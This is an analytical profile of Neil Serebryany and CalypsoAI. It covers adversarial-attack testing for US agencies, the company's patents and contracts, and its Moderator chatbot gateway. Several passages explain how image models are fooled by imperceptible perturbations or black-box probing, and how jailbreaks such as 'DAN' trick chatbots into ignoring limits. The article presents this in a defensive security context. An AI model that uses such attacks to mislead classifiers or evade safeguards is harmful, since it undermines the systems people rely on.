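# Neil Serebryany: founder and former chief executive of CalypsoAI

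## Who is Neil Serebryany, and how did he come to found CalypsoAI?

Neil Serebryany is a technology entrepreneur. In 2018 he founded CalypsoAI, a company that tests and protects artificial-intelligence systems. Before that he invested in start-ups and worked as a civilian at the US Defense Department. He ran CalypsoAI for about six years. In August 2024 Donnchadh Casey took over as chief executive, and Serebryany kept a seat on the board (CalypsoAI, 2024). In 2025 F5, a US networking and security company, agreed to buy CalypsoAI for $180 million.

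People in the industry now call this work AI security, which means protecting AI systems and the data that passes through them from attack, misuse and leakage. In 2018, the attacks that most worried specialists mainly targeted programs that sort and label things, especially pictures, rather than chatbots.

### Machine-learning models and adversarial attacks

A machine-learning model is a program built from examples rather than hand-written rules. Its developers supply the examples, such as a million labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match the labels. There may be millions of those numbers, and reading them explains very little. A developer can know that a model is right on 95% of the test photographs and have no idea which details of a picture it depends on.

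An adversarial attack takes advantage of this by deliberately altering an input so that the model gives a wrong answer, often so slightly that a person would not notice. The best-known example dates from 2014, when Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, then at Google, took a photograph of a panda that an image model labelled correctly with about 58% confidence. They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then shifted every value in that direction by the same tiny amount, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The picture still looked like the same panda to a person, but the model labelled it a gibbon with about 99% confidence.

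That method requires access to the model's internals, but attackers can often manage without it. In *AI Security with Adversarial Robustness and Explainable AI*, Mueller quotes Davey Gibian, one of CalypsoAI's early executives, on the usual way to do this. The attacker builds a second model that repeatedly makes tiny changes to the target's inputs until the target misclassifies them. Mueller gives a missed street sign as one example of the result.

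This bothered people in defence. In 2017 the Defense Department had launched Project Maven, which is now its flagship AI warfare programme, according to Revolving Door Project's *Cameron Stanley*. Maven's first job was to pick out objects in drone video, and an enemy would have good reason to look for a paint scheme or patch of tape that made the software mistake a truck for something else. The armed forces also had no settled way of checking a model before they relied on it. The Navy hired CalypsoAI in November 2019 to work on one, and the project summary in *SBIR-STTR Award* included the question "how resilient is the model to adversarial attack and performance errors?"

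### Before the company

Almost everything known about Serebryany's life before 2018 comes from his own company. The official biographies give no dates and don't name any school or university, investment firm, or office inside the Defense Department. CalypsoAI announced in the second half of 2023 that he was on the Forbes "30 Under 30" list for 2024, so he was almost certainly no older than 24 when the company started, and both of his earlier careers must have come before that.

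The first of them was venture capital, which means investing in young companies in return for a share of them. In its announcement, CalypsoAI described Serebryany as "one of the world's youngest venture capital investors". Almost the same phrase appears on his guest page for the business podcast Category Visionaries and in his SecurityInfoWatch author biography. All three seem to draw on the same press-office text, so the repetition doesn't make the claim more credible.

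Other people have had a similar title. The Harvard Crimson reported that Alex Banayan was 19 when Business Insider called him the world's youngest venture capitalist. By 2017 student investors were not especially rare. Ome (2017) reported in *New venture capital fund launches at Hopkins* that a fund named Contrary Capital opened that September at 55 US colleges, with 100 students looking for companies it could back. "One of the youngest" may well be true of Serebryany, but without an age, a fund or an investment to go with it, the description would also fit many other people.

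The jobs site Welcome to the Jungle does link Serebryany to one firm. It lists him, in the present tense, as a venture partner at Flex Capital, on a page that also records a funding round from April 2025. Judging by Flex Capital's newsletter, its venture partners introduce start-ups to the fund and help vet them, and some run other companies full time. So this is a side role and probably a later one, not the early career described in the biographies.

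The biographies describe his government job even more vaguely. The podcast's page describes Serebryany as a "DoD civilian" who worked on "the front lines of national security innovation". Welcome to the Jungle gives the job as "Innovation at the US Department of Defense", which could be part of an office's name or just a description. The department had a Defense Innovation Unit at the time, but none of these biographies says he worked there.

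### The founding story

Serebryany described the founding of CalypsoAI to Brett Stapper, the host of Category Visionaries, in the spring of 2024. According to the show's summary, which CalypsoAI (2024) reprinted, he saw in the "US intelligence community" how much AI could help analyze data and how many security weaknesses came with it, and those weaknesses inspired the company.

The biographies mention the Defense Department but not intelligence. Both versions could be true, since several of the largest American intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, are part of the Defense Department. But neither version gives the agency, system or year, which an outsider would need to check it.

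Serebryany's account of his motive has also changed a little. In March 2022, when the company was about to test models for the Defense Department, he spoke of "seeing the challenges with AI deployment firsthand" and of wanting to solve problems for the national security community. His remarks appeared in an announcement by the company's investor, Paladin Capital Group, *Paladin Portfolio Company CalypsoAI to Support $249 Million-Ceiling Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2022). By August 2024 the main customers were businesses, and in the announcement of the handover he described those at risk in 2018 as companies hurrying to use a powerful technology. Founders tend to tell the story that suits their current customers. The 2022 account is probably more reliable, because it is closer to the founding and fits better with what the company first sold.

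According to the podcast, the hard part at first was persuading anyone that the problem was real, and the government became the first paying customer. In July 2020, Axios' *AI security and ethics startup CalypsoAI lands $13 million in funding* (2020) reported that the company had a staff of 17 and had had paying customers for about a year. That would put the first sale in mid-2019, about ten months after the company started.

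### Who else was there

Victor Ardulov recalls in *Victor Ardulov's Homepage* that he met Serebryany "while at USC", the University of Southern California, where Ardulov was a doctoral student, and became "employee 1.5" and the founding technical member of the team. It is not clear from this account whether Serebryany was also a student. They must have met between August 2017, when Ardulov began his doctorate, and September 2018, which *Ardulov CV* (Ardulov, 2021) gives as his start date as co-founder and chief scientist.

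Ardulov had a degree in computer engineering and had spent two years at HRL Laboratories, a research company in Malibu, working partly on systems in which several software agents learn to cooperate. Ardulov's doctoral research, done alongside the job, was on the language of children in forensic interviews. In *Victor Ardulov Resume Spring 2023*, Ardulov (2023) describes drawing up the first technical road map while the company was still raising money, then building prototypes for four versions of the product, before leaving in September 2022. Ardulov was also the principal investigator on an early Air Force contract, *Secure AI*.

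According to the CV, Ardulov developed ways to benchmark models automatically and to test them against different attacks, taking into account how severe each attack was. Ardulov also studied whether compressing or re-encoding incoming data could protect a model already in use. Adversarial changes are very fine-grained, and compression discards fine detail, so it may remove the attack too.

Gibian can also claim to be a founder. The official biography, U.S. Department of Defense's *David Gibian*, lists "co-founding CalypsoAI" alongside leading teams at Palantir, the data-analysis company, and serving as an enlisted airman. Gibian now holds a senior AI post in the department. In April 2019, Calypso AI (2019), as the company then spelled its name, announced that Steve Holton, an executive with more than 20 years in cloud and security software, had completed the "founding team" by joining as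 president and chief operating officer, which would mean the founding took at least seven months.

Two patents from 2020, detailed in Ardulov's CV, are firmer evidence of who worked on the technology. One covers an "adversarial vulnerability audit tool" and names Ardulov, Serebryany, Gibian and T. Sweatt as inventors. The other covers "robustness characterization", roughly a measure of how well a model holds up when its inputs change or come under attack. It lists Serebryany first, followed by Ardulov, Gibian and two other colleagues. Serebryany's biographies all mention "multiple patents", a claim that anyone can look up.

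The company's description of its founders as a group is less well supported. In 2019 it called them "an elite military research team" with experience at the Defense Department, NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The 2022 announcement called them "DARPA, NASA, and DoD veterans". Paladin Capital Group's page about the company adds IARPA, the equivalent agency for intelligence. The Defense Department claim is fair, given Serebryany's job there and Gibian's time in the Air Force. The NASA claim may refer to Ardulov, who spent a summer as an intern and a few months as a volunteer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, building tools for viewing Mars and Earth data. The biographies of Serebryany and Gibian don't mention DARPA, and neither does Ardulov's CV. Other early employees may have worked there, but "elite military research team" is a generous description of a group whose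 chief scientist was a graduate student.

### Founder or co-founder, 2018 or 2019

Sources describe Serebryany as both founder and co-founder. The March 2022 announcement called him "CEO and co-founder", and the podcast's page also has "Co-Founder". CalypsoAI called him "Founder" when it publicised the podcast episode and again when it announced the handover, though his own words in the latter were "when we founded CalypsoAI". A directory of small firms with government research awards, *Calypso AI Corporation*, lists Serebryany as founder, Ardulov as co-founder, and Gibian as "CBO", presumably chief business officer. This roughly fits the phrase "employee 1.5", which suggests that Serebryany had the company, or at least the idea of it, and that Ardulov joined before there was much else.

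The directory also gives 2019 as the founding year. Nearly every other source gives 2018, including The Irish Times' *CalypsoAI to double Irish workforce as it opens co-headquarters in Dublin* (2024). The best evidence for 2018 is Ardulov's CV, because it gives a month and Ardulov had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The 2019 date might come from registration paperwork, or it might be a mistake.

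### Did an AI security industry exist in 2018?

The founding year matters mostly because of the claims Serebryany has based on it. In the August 2024 announcement, he said that "the AI security industry didn't exist" at the founding and that "We built an industry". The Forbes announcement goes further, crediting him with personally establishing the AI security category shortly after he left government. The SecurityInfoWatch biography says his early career "spurred him to create AI Security".

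The last of these is wrong as a claim about the subject. The panda experiment was four years old when CalypsoAI started. Szegedy and colleagues had reported the same weakness in image models in 2013, and the general problem is older. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues published *Adversarial Classification*, which examines the contest between a learned spam filter and a spammer who keeps altering messages to get past it. Whoever drew up such a company's technical road map in 2018 had a large research literature to start from.

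Serebryany's claim about an industry is narrower and harder to refute, since that would take a company that was already selling protection for machine-learning models before September 2018, and CalypsoAI's announcements do not discuss competitors. The claim also has some support. If the podcast's account is right, buyers had to be persuaded that there was a problem, which is not usually necessary in an established market.

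Serebryany's claim to have built the industry soon after founding CalypsoAI fits badly with how the company described itself. In its 2019 announcement it said its business was "building trust in artificial intelligence systems", and in March 2022 it was still calling itself the market leader in "testing and validation". Axios had used the term "AI security" in 2020, but CalypsoAI did not make it central to either announcement. By the time of the Forbes list, the company was "the leader in AI Security". Around then a rival, HiddenLayer, was also selling protection for models. Introducing an interview with HiddenLayer's chief executive amid the excitement over generative AI, the podcast host Monaghan called the field "an emerging category right now". If it was still emerging then, Serebryany was probably right that there was not much of an industry in 2018, but he probably overstated how soon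 he had created one.

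## What did CalypsoAI do for the US government under Serebryany?

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, CalypsoAI mostly sold test and evaluation, which means measuring how a model performs and where it fails, before and during its use. A typical customer was an agency that had bought or was about to buy a model from a contractor, and had only the contractor's word that it worked.

In *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), CalypsoAI commented at length on the second draft of guidance on AI risks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The company argued that an outsider should test AI models, so that developers aren't "checking their own homework". It also thought developers relied too much on standard scores such as the F1 score, which combines how many of a model's detections are correct with how many of the real objects it finds. CalypsoAI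 gave the example of a model on a drone, which would not perform the same over Ukraine as over Afghanistan because the ground is different.

The example is a good one, but the company's explanation of it was wrong. It told NIST that such scores measure only how a model does on its training data. Developers normally calculate them on examples kept out of training, and a tester can calculate an F1 score on foggy pictures. A model can still score well and then fail somewhere new, because the held-back pictures tend to come from the same places, seasons and cameras as the training pictures. CalypsoAI also asked NIST to make the guidance more than voluntary, which would probably have brought more customers to independent testers such as itself.

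### How an independent test works

The people who would use a model first set the test conditions to match what they expected in the field. CalypsoAI said in its comments on NIST's first draft that these users were the ones who knew how much fog to expect, or how likely an attack was. The agency then uploaded the model and a set of test data, as Mitchell Sipus of CalypsoAI explained in an article summarised by GovCon Wire. The software measured what CalypsoAI called the model's benchmark performance, then ran the model again on altered copies of the same data.

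Many of the alterations imitated ordinary bad conditions, such as rain, blur, a moving subject or a heavily compressed image. Others were adversarial attacks, which CalypsoAI says it ran both with access to the model's internals ("white box") and without it ("black box"). It also tested whether an outsider could extract sensitive training data from the model, which is important if the training pictures were secret.

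In an example with invented numbers, an army unit wants a model that tells trucks from tanks in drone pictures, and decides that accuracy below 85% is unacceptable. The tester has 1,000 labelled pictures and makes three altered copies of the set.

| Condition (invented figures) | Correct answers out of 1,000 | Accuracy | Loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 940 | 94% | – |
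| Light fog | 890 | 89% | 5 |
| Heavy fog | 610 | 61% | 33 |
| Adversarial attack | 240 | 24% | 70 |

Suppose the unit expects heavy fog on one day in ten and clear weather on the others. The model's average accuracy would then be 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 61%, or about 91%, comfortably above the minimum. But on days with heavy fog it would get nearly four pictures in ten wrong. The commander might therefore use the model in clear weather and light fog and leave the rest to human analysts.

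The attack result is harder to act on. If the attack changed individual pixels, an enemy would need access to the drone's video feed to repeat it. Painting a truck would be much easier, but the unit would need a different test to find out how well that works.

The last step was a report. *CalypsoAI Solutions for the Public Sector*, a product page from the government software reseller Carahsoft, lists the report's contents: the model's performance, the setting in which the agency would use it, and the reasons for accepting or rejecting it. CalypsoAI wanted experts on the mission to decide whether to accept the model.

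This sort of test is limited by how realistic the simulated fog is and by which conditions the testers think to include. The company could more plausibly offer speed. It told NIST that attacking a model by hand typically took at least 8 to 15 months, and that automation cut this to days or even hours. It later put the speedup at 60 to 80 times. The two figures roughly agree, but both come from the seller, and neither is backed by a measured comparison.

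### VESPR Validate and CalypsoAI Labs

The software that ran these tests was VESPR Validate. Sources disagree on when it launched. Paladin Capital Group's *Enabling safe and confident use of large language models and generative AI* gives 2020, while CalypsoAI (2021) announced the launch of "VESPR" in June 2021. SecurityWeek's *AI Cybersecurity Company CalypsoAI Raises $13 Million* described a platform named Vespr in July 2020, so the earlier date is right for some form of the product. The longer name was in use by November 2021, when it appeared in FCW's *VESPR Validate* (2021).

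The product seems to have narrowed since 2020, when customers could use Vespr to create and deploy models as well as test them. Carahsoft's page describes VESPR Validate only as an independent testing platform, with more than 15 tests. The change was probably sensible, because a company that helps build a model is badly placed to test it independently.

CalypsoAI set up CalypsoAI Labs, its unit for custom work, in the Washington area in early 2020. According to Paladin Capital Group's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Company CalypsoAI Announces $13 Million in Series A Funding*, the unit worked with government agencies, universities and private firms on national security applications. Tyler Sweatt, a former military officer, ran it. SXSW's speaker biography, *Tyler Sweatt*, states that he had earlier founded and sold a consulting firm named Future Tense. The buyer was very likely CalypsoAI,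 because a later Air Force contract gives the unit's legal name as "Future Tense LLC".

### The patents

Serebryany is an inventor on four US patents, listed on *Neil Serebryany*, a page on a patent-ranking site. They cover two inventions, with two patents for each.

Serebryany invented the "adversarial vulnerability audit tool" with Ardulov, Gibian and Sweatt. It has two patents, 10,839,268 (17 November 2020) and 11,386,300 (12 July 2022). The other invention, "machine learning model robustness characterization", has patents 10,846,407 (24 November 2020) and 11,899,794 (13 February 2024). Ardulov and Gibian are also named on these, along with Brendan Quinlivan, who managed machine learning at the company, and Ilja Moisejevs, its head of product. The later patent in each pair has the same title and inventors as the earlier one, so it probably extends protection for the original idea rather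 than covering a new one.

According to the abstract on Ardulov's page for the patent *Artificial intelligence adversarial vulnerability audit tool*, the tool starts with an image that a model classifies in a known way. It changes the image slightly, feeds it back to the model, and repeats this until the model gives a different answer. Then it reports which changes caused the different answer.

This resembles the attack Gibian described, except that the model's owner gets the result and can see whether a faint speckle was enough to change the answer or the picture had to be badly damaged. Researchers already knew the general method by then, so the patents are better evidence that Serebryany took part in the technical work than that he and his colleagues discovered something fundamental.

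### The research contracts

The clearest record of government money is a set of SBIR awards, which are US government research contracts or grants reserved for small businesses. Phase I provides a modest sum to test whether an idea is feasible, and Phase II funds its development. In Phase III, an agency buys the result or develops it further with money from outside the programme.

The directory *Calypso AI Corporation* lists three projects, and its entries for each one break the totals down by phase.

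| Customer and work | Phase I | Phase II | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy: ways to certify models before use (2019–2020) | $149,855 | None listed | $149,855 |
| Air Force: "Secure AI" (2019–2022) | $49,983 | $3,250,000 | $3,299,983 |
| Air Force: testing models that read radar images (2021–2023) | $49,589 | $735,253 | $784,842 |

Together they come to about $4.2 million, and one contract accounts for more than three-quarters of it.

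Gibian ran the Navy project, *(9) Trusted (Certified) AI*, which lasted five months. It was part of a five-year agreement that allowed the Navy to order more work, but the Navy seems not to have done so. *N6833520G1039*, the agreement's entry in HigherGov's database of federal contracts, shows that the agreement is now closed and that the amount committed under it is still $149,855.

The large Air Force contract, *Secure AI*, began in August 2020. CalypsoAI was to adapt Vespr to the Air Force's way of working, test it repeatedly with users, design reports for senior leaders and continue its research on attacks. Ten months later, the company announced VESPR as the product of "years of independently funded research". That description is hard to reconcile with a $3.25 million government contract to develop it, although the company already had a version of Vespr when the contract started.

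In the last project, CalypsoAI Labs worked with the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, which analyses foreign air and space threats. The project summary, *Improved Accuracy and Speed for GEOINT Missions*, concerns synthetic aperture radar, which makes images from reflected radio waves and so works at night and through cloud. The images are grainy and look quite unlike photographs, and tests built around fog and camera blur don't work very well on them. According to Intelligence Community News' *CalypsoAI starts work with NASIC*, the plan was to extend VESPR Validate to this data.

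### The $249 million agreement

In March 2022, CalypsoAI announced that it would provide testing under a blanket purchase agreement set up by the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Defense Department's AI office. The agreement allowed orders of up to $249 million in total but did not commit the government to spending anything.

Noblis, a non-profit science and technology organisation, held the agreement. Noblis' *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Fact Sheet* (2023) lists it as the prime contractor, with CalypsoAI and the technology firm i3 as "teammates". Orders would go to Noblis, which would then pay the others for their share of the work.

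The Army signed agreements on the JAIC's behalf with 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses and 35 large ones. LMI, a consulting firm, cited the same $249 million figure when it announced its selection, and GovCon Wire (2022) reported that the JAIC had "awarded Scale AI a $249 million blanket purchase agreement". If each of the 79 vendors had earned that amount, the total would have been nearly $20 billion.

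An equal split of the full ceiling would have given each vendor about $3.2 million over five years, and Noblis would have had to divide its share among three organisations. Some vendors could get much more, and others nothing. The JAIC's notice also includes a limit of up to $15 million per award. If that limit applied to the whole Noblis agreement, the team's maximum would be far below the full ceiling.

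These announcements give no sign that CalypsoAI received any orders. Noblis' fact sheet, published about 14 months into the agreement, describes the three organisations' skills and earlier work but mentions no tasks under the agreement. This doesn't prove there were none, especially as payments to CalypsoAI would have passed through Noblis. But the agreement's ceiling is not evidence of CalypsoAI's revenue. The same is true of a second JAIC agreement, for preparing data for AI use, which had a ceiling of $241.6 million. WashingtonExec (2022) reported that Noblis was again the prime contractor and CalypsoAI one of four partners.

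### Airport screening

CalypsoAI's work for the Department of Homeland Security is less well documented than its Air Force work. The department's science directorate was running a programme, Screening at Speed, to make airport checks faster. CalypsoAI (2022) announced that the department had used VESPR Validate to test models for screening passengers, and that the company would now use it to test models that look for banned items in X-ray images of carry-on bags.

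In the announcement, Serebryany said "it is critical that these models work 100% of the time". No image model does, and a good test would show an airport how often a model misses a knife and how often it flags a harmless hairdryer. The company said its testing had saved time and created trust, but it gave no error rates, hours saved or contract value. Defense Daily's *Contract Awards* reported that the same directorate awarded $1 million to another small company, Synthetik, for simulated passengers and bags for training such models, though CalypsoAI's contract may have been worth more or less.

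### What the first customer brought, and what it cost

According to the summary of the podcast interview that CalypsoAI publicised in April 2024, Serebryany said that selling to government had brought substantial early revenue, a chance to do joint research, and credibility with businesses. He said the drawback was having to balance products made for government against what companies in general needed.

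The claim about revenue is plausible. The directory lists CalypsoAI's annual revenue as between $2.5 million and $5 million, on a profile last edited in November 2021. If the Air Force spread its $3.25 million evenly over the 17 months of the contract, it paid about $2.3 million a year, or between just under half and about nine-tenths of the company's revenue. Investors were still the larger source of cash, putting in $13 million in July 2020 alone.

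The company also used the credibility this work gave it, naming the Air Force and Homeland Security as customers in both its 2021 and 2022 announcements. A research contract is weaker evidence that software works than a large purchase of the finished product, because the agency is partly paying to find that out. Still, a bank choosing between two unknown start-ups might reasonably prefer the one the Air Force had already looked into.

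Banks were the obvious next customers. Axios reported in 2020 that CalypsoAI was focusing on finance as well as the federal government. According to Carahsoft's page, financial regulators already required independent reviews of models, largely because of the 2008 crisis. But most of the tests that CalypsoAI advertised were for images, and a bank that uses a model to decide on loans has little use for tests involving simulated fog or radar pictures of foreign aircraft.

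After chatbots arrived, CalypsoAI began offering Moderator, a tool for controlling their use that nearly any office might buy. The company listed Moderator first and VESPR Validate second in a product summary written after ChatGPT's launch for the website of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm.

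## What did Serebryany argue about the risks of generative AI?

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave CalypsoAI a much larger market. Its earlier customers had wanted to know whether a model would work before they relied on it. By early 2023, office workers were using chatbots, often without asking, and employers wanted to know what staff were typing into them. In April, CalypsoAI (2023) launched Moderator, which it called "the only solution available" for securing organisations that used large language models (LLMs). Over the next year or so, Serebryany wrote and spoke often about the risks of generative AI, which produces text, pictures or other material on request.

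In the summer of 2023 he also told the technology site Tomorrow's World Today that he had worked at an agency "responsible for spy satellites", which would have needed about 2 million people to analyse its data. AI was the obvious substitute, but nobody could tell him how to prevent tampering. He was very junior and his white paper on the subject led to nothing, so he started the company instead. The agency was probably the National Reconnaissance Office or the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, either of which would fit both versions of his government career. Biographical notes under two of his later articles name his investment firm, Jump Investors, and mention research at what must be the University of Southern California, where Ardulov met him.

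### How Moderator worked

Moderator was an LLM gateway, which is software between users and a language model that checks, records and can block requests and answers. Without a gateway, if a bank employee pastes a draft memo about a possible merger into ChatGPT to make it sound more professional, the memo goes straight to OpenAI.

With a gateway, the employee reaches the chatbot through Moderator, which checks the memo with a set of "scanners" before anything leaves the bank. Intellyx's *CalypsoAI*, a short analyst brief, lists sensitive data, source code and copyrighted text among what they could detect. A card number is easier to find because it has a standard format. A merger memo looks much like any other business writing, so a scanner would need a list of project names or a model that recognises the subject.

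If a scanner flags a request, Moderator blocks it. The employee can then remove the confidential part and continue, as the industry analyst Andy Thurai explained in SiliconANGLE's *CalypsoAI raises $23M to stop employees sharing sensitive data* (2023). By May 2024 customers could also build their own scanners and choose which categories to block or redact, according to SiliconANGLE's *CalypsoAI beefs up generative AI chatbot moderation with customizable security scanners* (2024). Fixed lists had been a nuisance for some users. CalypsoAI's *Are You Covered?* (2023) gives the example of a medical researcher whose ordinary vocabulary a chatbot might treat as inappropriate.

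If the scanners find nothing, Moderator passes the memo to the chatbot, then scans the answer for problems such as malicious code. Administrators can later look up who asked what, what the chatbot answered and how much the exchange cost.

That record is itself a risk, because a complete history of what employees tried to paste into a chatbot contains company secrets that someone has to protect. Filters of this kind also miss some confidential or harmful text, especially if someone has reworded it, and block some harmless text. The gateway checks only what passes through it, so an employer still has to forbid or block direct access to chatbots, such as an employee opening ChatGPT on a phone.

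### Which risks came first

Serebryany listed the risks in a different order for different audiences. When Tomorrow's World Today asked for the main risks, he began with phishing, because criminals could now generate millions of personalised emails and keep up the conversation with anyone who replied. CalypsoAI's Moderator could do little about this, because criminals don't send their requests through the victim's gateway.

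The second risk he described was jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its developers' limits. He said ChatGPT would refuse to list websites with pirated films, but might produce the same list for someone who claimed to want to avoid them. Moderator had a library of known tricks. It would block an attempt and alert the security team.

For businesses, he put more weight on leaks. Serebryany (2024) used the merger memo to explain them in *Solving the Challenges of Enterprise-Wide Adoption of Generative AI Models*, an article for a banking magazine. Confidential information first leaves the organisation, then becomes the property of the model's provider, whose own security may be weak. The provider may use it to train the next model, and a competitor may be able to extract it by asking the right question.

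The first step is certain and the third is possible, but the second is wrong as a general rule, because OpenAI's terms left users owning what they typed. The risk in the third step depended on the contract. By the time the article appeared, OpenAI was selling a business version of ChatGPT and did not train on those customers' prompts by default.

RH-ISAC's *The Challenges of and Solutions for Enterprise-Wide Adoption of Generative AI Models* is almost the same article for retailers, with a customer's account details in place of the merger. It ends by recommending Moderator by name. The banking version recommends only a "weightless" layer of security software, which is how the company described Moderator.

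Serebryany also worried that an employee might run malicious code from a chatbot's answer or believe a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. In SiliconANGLE's *Harnessing generative AI for global profit growth* (2024), he described a feature that let companies check whether answers were true and build their own store of trustworthy information. This would help more with questions that staff ask repeatedly than with new ones.

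Serebryany (2023), in *The One Where The Tech Flex Was Followed By A Quantum Leap*, predicted that a typical company would soon deal with more than 50 models, giving attackers more targets. He also thought that people would become complacent about what models wrote, so human checking would matter more. In a discussion summarised in CalypsoAI's *A Conversation on The Art of Secure Innovation* (2024), he extended this prediction to include "many, many AI agents" and argued for rules on which employees could use which systems. The other two speakers, Gary McGraw and Jim Routh, were advisers to his company.

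### "The wrong approaches"

Serebryany made his best-known argument in June 2023, in the announcement of CalypsoAI's new funding on Paladin Capital Group's website. He said many organisations might think that banning LLMs or writing guidelines would reduce the risk. He called these "the wrong approaches" and said they would turn those organisations into "digital laggards" while competitors used the technology successfully.

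This argument is about how a ban hurts the employer. In the announcement, Serebryany didn't make the probably stronger argument that employees would ignore a ban. He also gave no separate reason for rejecting written guidelines, which don't stop anyone from using a chatbot. Thurai told SiliconANGLE that training and general policies might not be enough to prevent harmful use.

Serebryany soon moved towards arguing that guidelines were not enough, which is easier to defend than arguing that they were wrong. In the banking article, he recommended preventing leaks by training employees, writing policies on proper use, making each person's use traceable and adding filters. In an article for InformationWeek, which CalypsoAI reprinted in the spring of 2024, he recommended acceptable-use policies and called a well-trained team "your best defense against threat actors". By then he was recommending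 the guidelines he had dismissed a year before, along with software to enforce them.

### Regulation and loss of control

In the Tomorrow's World Today interview, Serebryany preferred standards and "simple common sense things", such as independent risk assessments, to very specific mandates. He said the technology was changing so fast that a regulator might discover six months later that it had prevented something useful.

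In 2022 his company had asked NIST to make its guidance on AI risks more than voluntary. The two positions are compatible if a government requires an outside assessment but doesn't prescribe how models must work.

Serebryany came closest to discussing loss of control in *Generative AI*, an article for the trade site Solutions Review. Its place in CalypsoAI's list of news suggests it appeared between late June and mid-October 2023. He compared generative AI to the steam engine and the printing press, and complained of "a chorus of doom-and-gloomers" who insisted that nobody could control it. He accepted that control would be very difficult, but wrote that "doing nothing is not an option" and that the industry had to agree on universal controls, test them and protect them from attack.

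Serebryany used "control" to mean stopping people from misusing AI. His examples were students' essays, copyright disputes, and "DAN", a jailbreak whose name stood for "Do Anything Now". In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Serebryany didn't address that argument in the Solutions Review article, or in the articles he signed in December 2023 and February 2024. He also didn't discuss models that might pursue goals their developers never intended. He mentioned "well-intended actors" who saw AI's existence as a threat, but only to say that the industry must protect the technology from them. When Tomorrow's World Today asked what he would tell people who feared generative AI, he talked about productivity and incomes.

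In the Solutions Review article, Serebryany also called for independent, continuous testing, which had been CalypsoAI's business before ChatGPT. His reason was mistaken. He wrote that the technology is called "generative" because it keeps expanding the body of knowledge it depends on. The name means that it generates things, and a chatbot doesn't normally retrain itself as people use it. Repeated testing is still sensible, because providers often replace their models and users keep finding new jailbreaks.

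### Why employers restricted chatbots

Samsung banned generative AI at work in May 2023 after misuse of ChatGPT caused a leak, according to Forrester's *BYOAI Is Here*. Many other employers considered doing the same, according to the headline of HRM Online's *3 in 4 employers considering banning ChatGPT at work*. Barbara Evans, a professor of law and engineering at the University of Florida, raised another risk, telling TechNewsWorld that firms selling information to clients could face lawsuits if a chatbot got it wrong.

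Some government bans on chatbots allowed exceptions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, blocked outside chatbots on its network and devices but made exceptions for research and for non-sensitive uses. To get an exception, employees had to describe their planned use and acknowledge a rule against exposing internal data.

The Departments of Energy, Veterans Affairs and Agriculture followed with steps to ban generative AI tools, GZERO Media reported, and the House of Representatives prohibited staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because it might send House data to cloud services the House had not approved. The National Archives blocked ChatGPT from 6 May 2024. In an email quoted in 404 Media's *National Archives Bans Employee Use of ChatGPT*, the agency told staff that ChatGPT reused people's input in its answers to others "with no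 limitations". That was an exaggeration, but the Archives also argued, more convincingly, that it would have no way to get sensitive data removed once an employee had entered it. The agency was also considering Copilot and Google's Gemini as safer alternatives, according to Potomac Officers Club.

The Air Force's obstacle was certification, which buying a filter would not have provided. Colonel Joseph Chapa, the service's chief data and AI officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Government Agencies Leverage AI Tools and Large Language Models* that language models were not approved for its more sensitive data, so everything had to stay "completely unclassified".

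Serebryany was selling an alternative to a ban, Moderator, which gave him a commercial interest in the argument but doesn't make him wrong. A cautious employer would still have wanted evidence that Moderator worked, and the company's launch and funding announcements gave no figures for how many leaks it caught. The funding announcement described its users as banks, insurers and government organisations, without naming any.

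Forbes named Serebryany to its "30 Under 30" list in the enterprise technology category, according to CalypsoAI. In November 2023, CalypsoAI joined FedStart, a Palantir programme that lets other companies run their products inside a computing environment the government has already accredited. Palantir itself became a customer the following June, according to CalypsoAI (2024). The FedStart announcement credited CalypsoAI with helping the Air Force and Homeland Security deploy generative AI, although the company's documented work for them was on models that process images.

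### What happened to the bans

Serebryany wanted organisations to let their staff use chatbots under controls, and several large parts of the US government have since done so. The Air Force built its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, and OpenAI offered ChatGPT Gov, which agencies can run themselves in Microsoft's government cloud. Collen Roller, who had led NIPRGPT, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *How Federal Agencies Are Building Secure Mission Ready GPTs*, "if you're not using gen AI in 2025, you're slow at your job." In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff could use commercial chatbots, starting with a government version of Gemini.

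Civilian government offices also adopted generative AI. By 2026 the Senate had approved Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot, and the State Department was running an internal chatbot, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available*.

These agencies mostly dealt with leaks by changing where the data went. If the model runs on government servers, or under a contract that limits what the provider may keep, pasting a memo into it is much less dangerous. A gateway can still help, for example by keeping one department's secrets from another, but it is no longer the main protection. The early restrictions look fairly reasonable because they gave agencies time to arrange something safer. It is hard to tell whether a year or two of waiting made them "digital laggards" without comparing them with similar agencies that didn't wait.

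Serebryany also argued that customers should be able to switch between models, and the State Department's experience supports this. After the Trump administration fell out with Anthropic, the department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which left its chatbot with information only up to May 2024. Software that works with any model makes such a change easier, but it can't make the new model as good as the old one.

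The evidence on whether employees obey AI bans is weaker than confident claims about it suggest. Forrester guessed that many Samsung employees had probably kept using AI. The figure that best supports Serebryany's case comes from a 2025 report by his own company, which sold a remedy for the problem. According to the report's headline, listed on a CalypsoAI (2023) news page, 52% of US employees were willing to break policy to use AI. That figure measures willingness, not how many employees actually broke policy.

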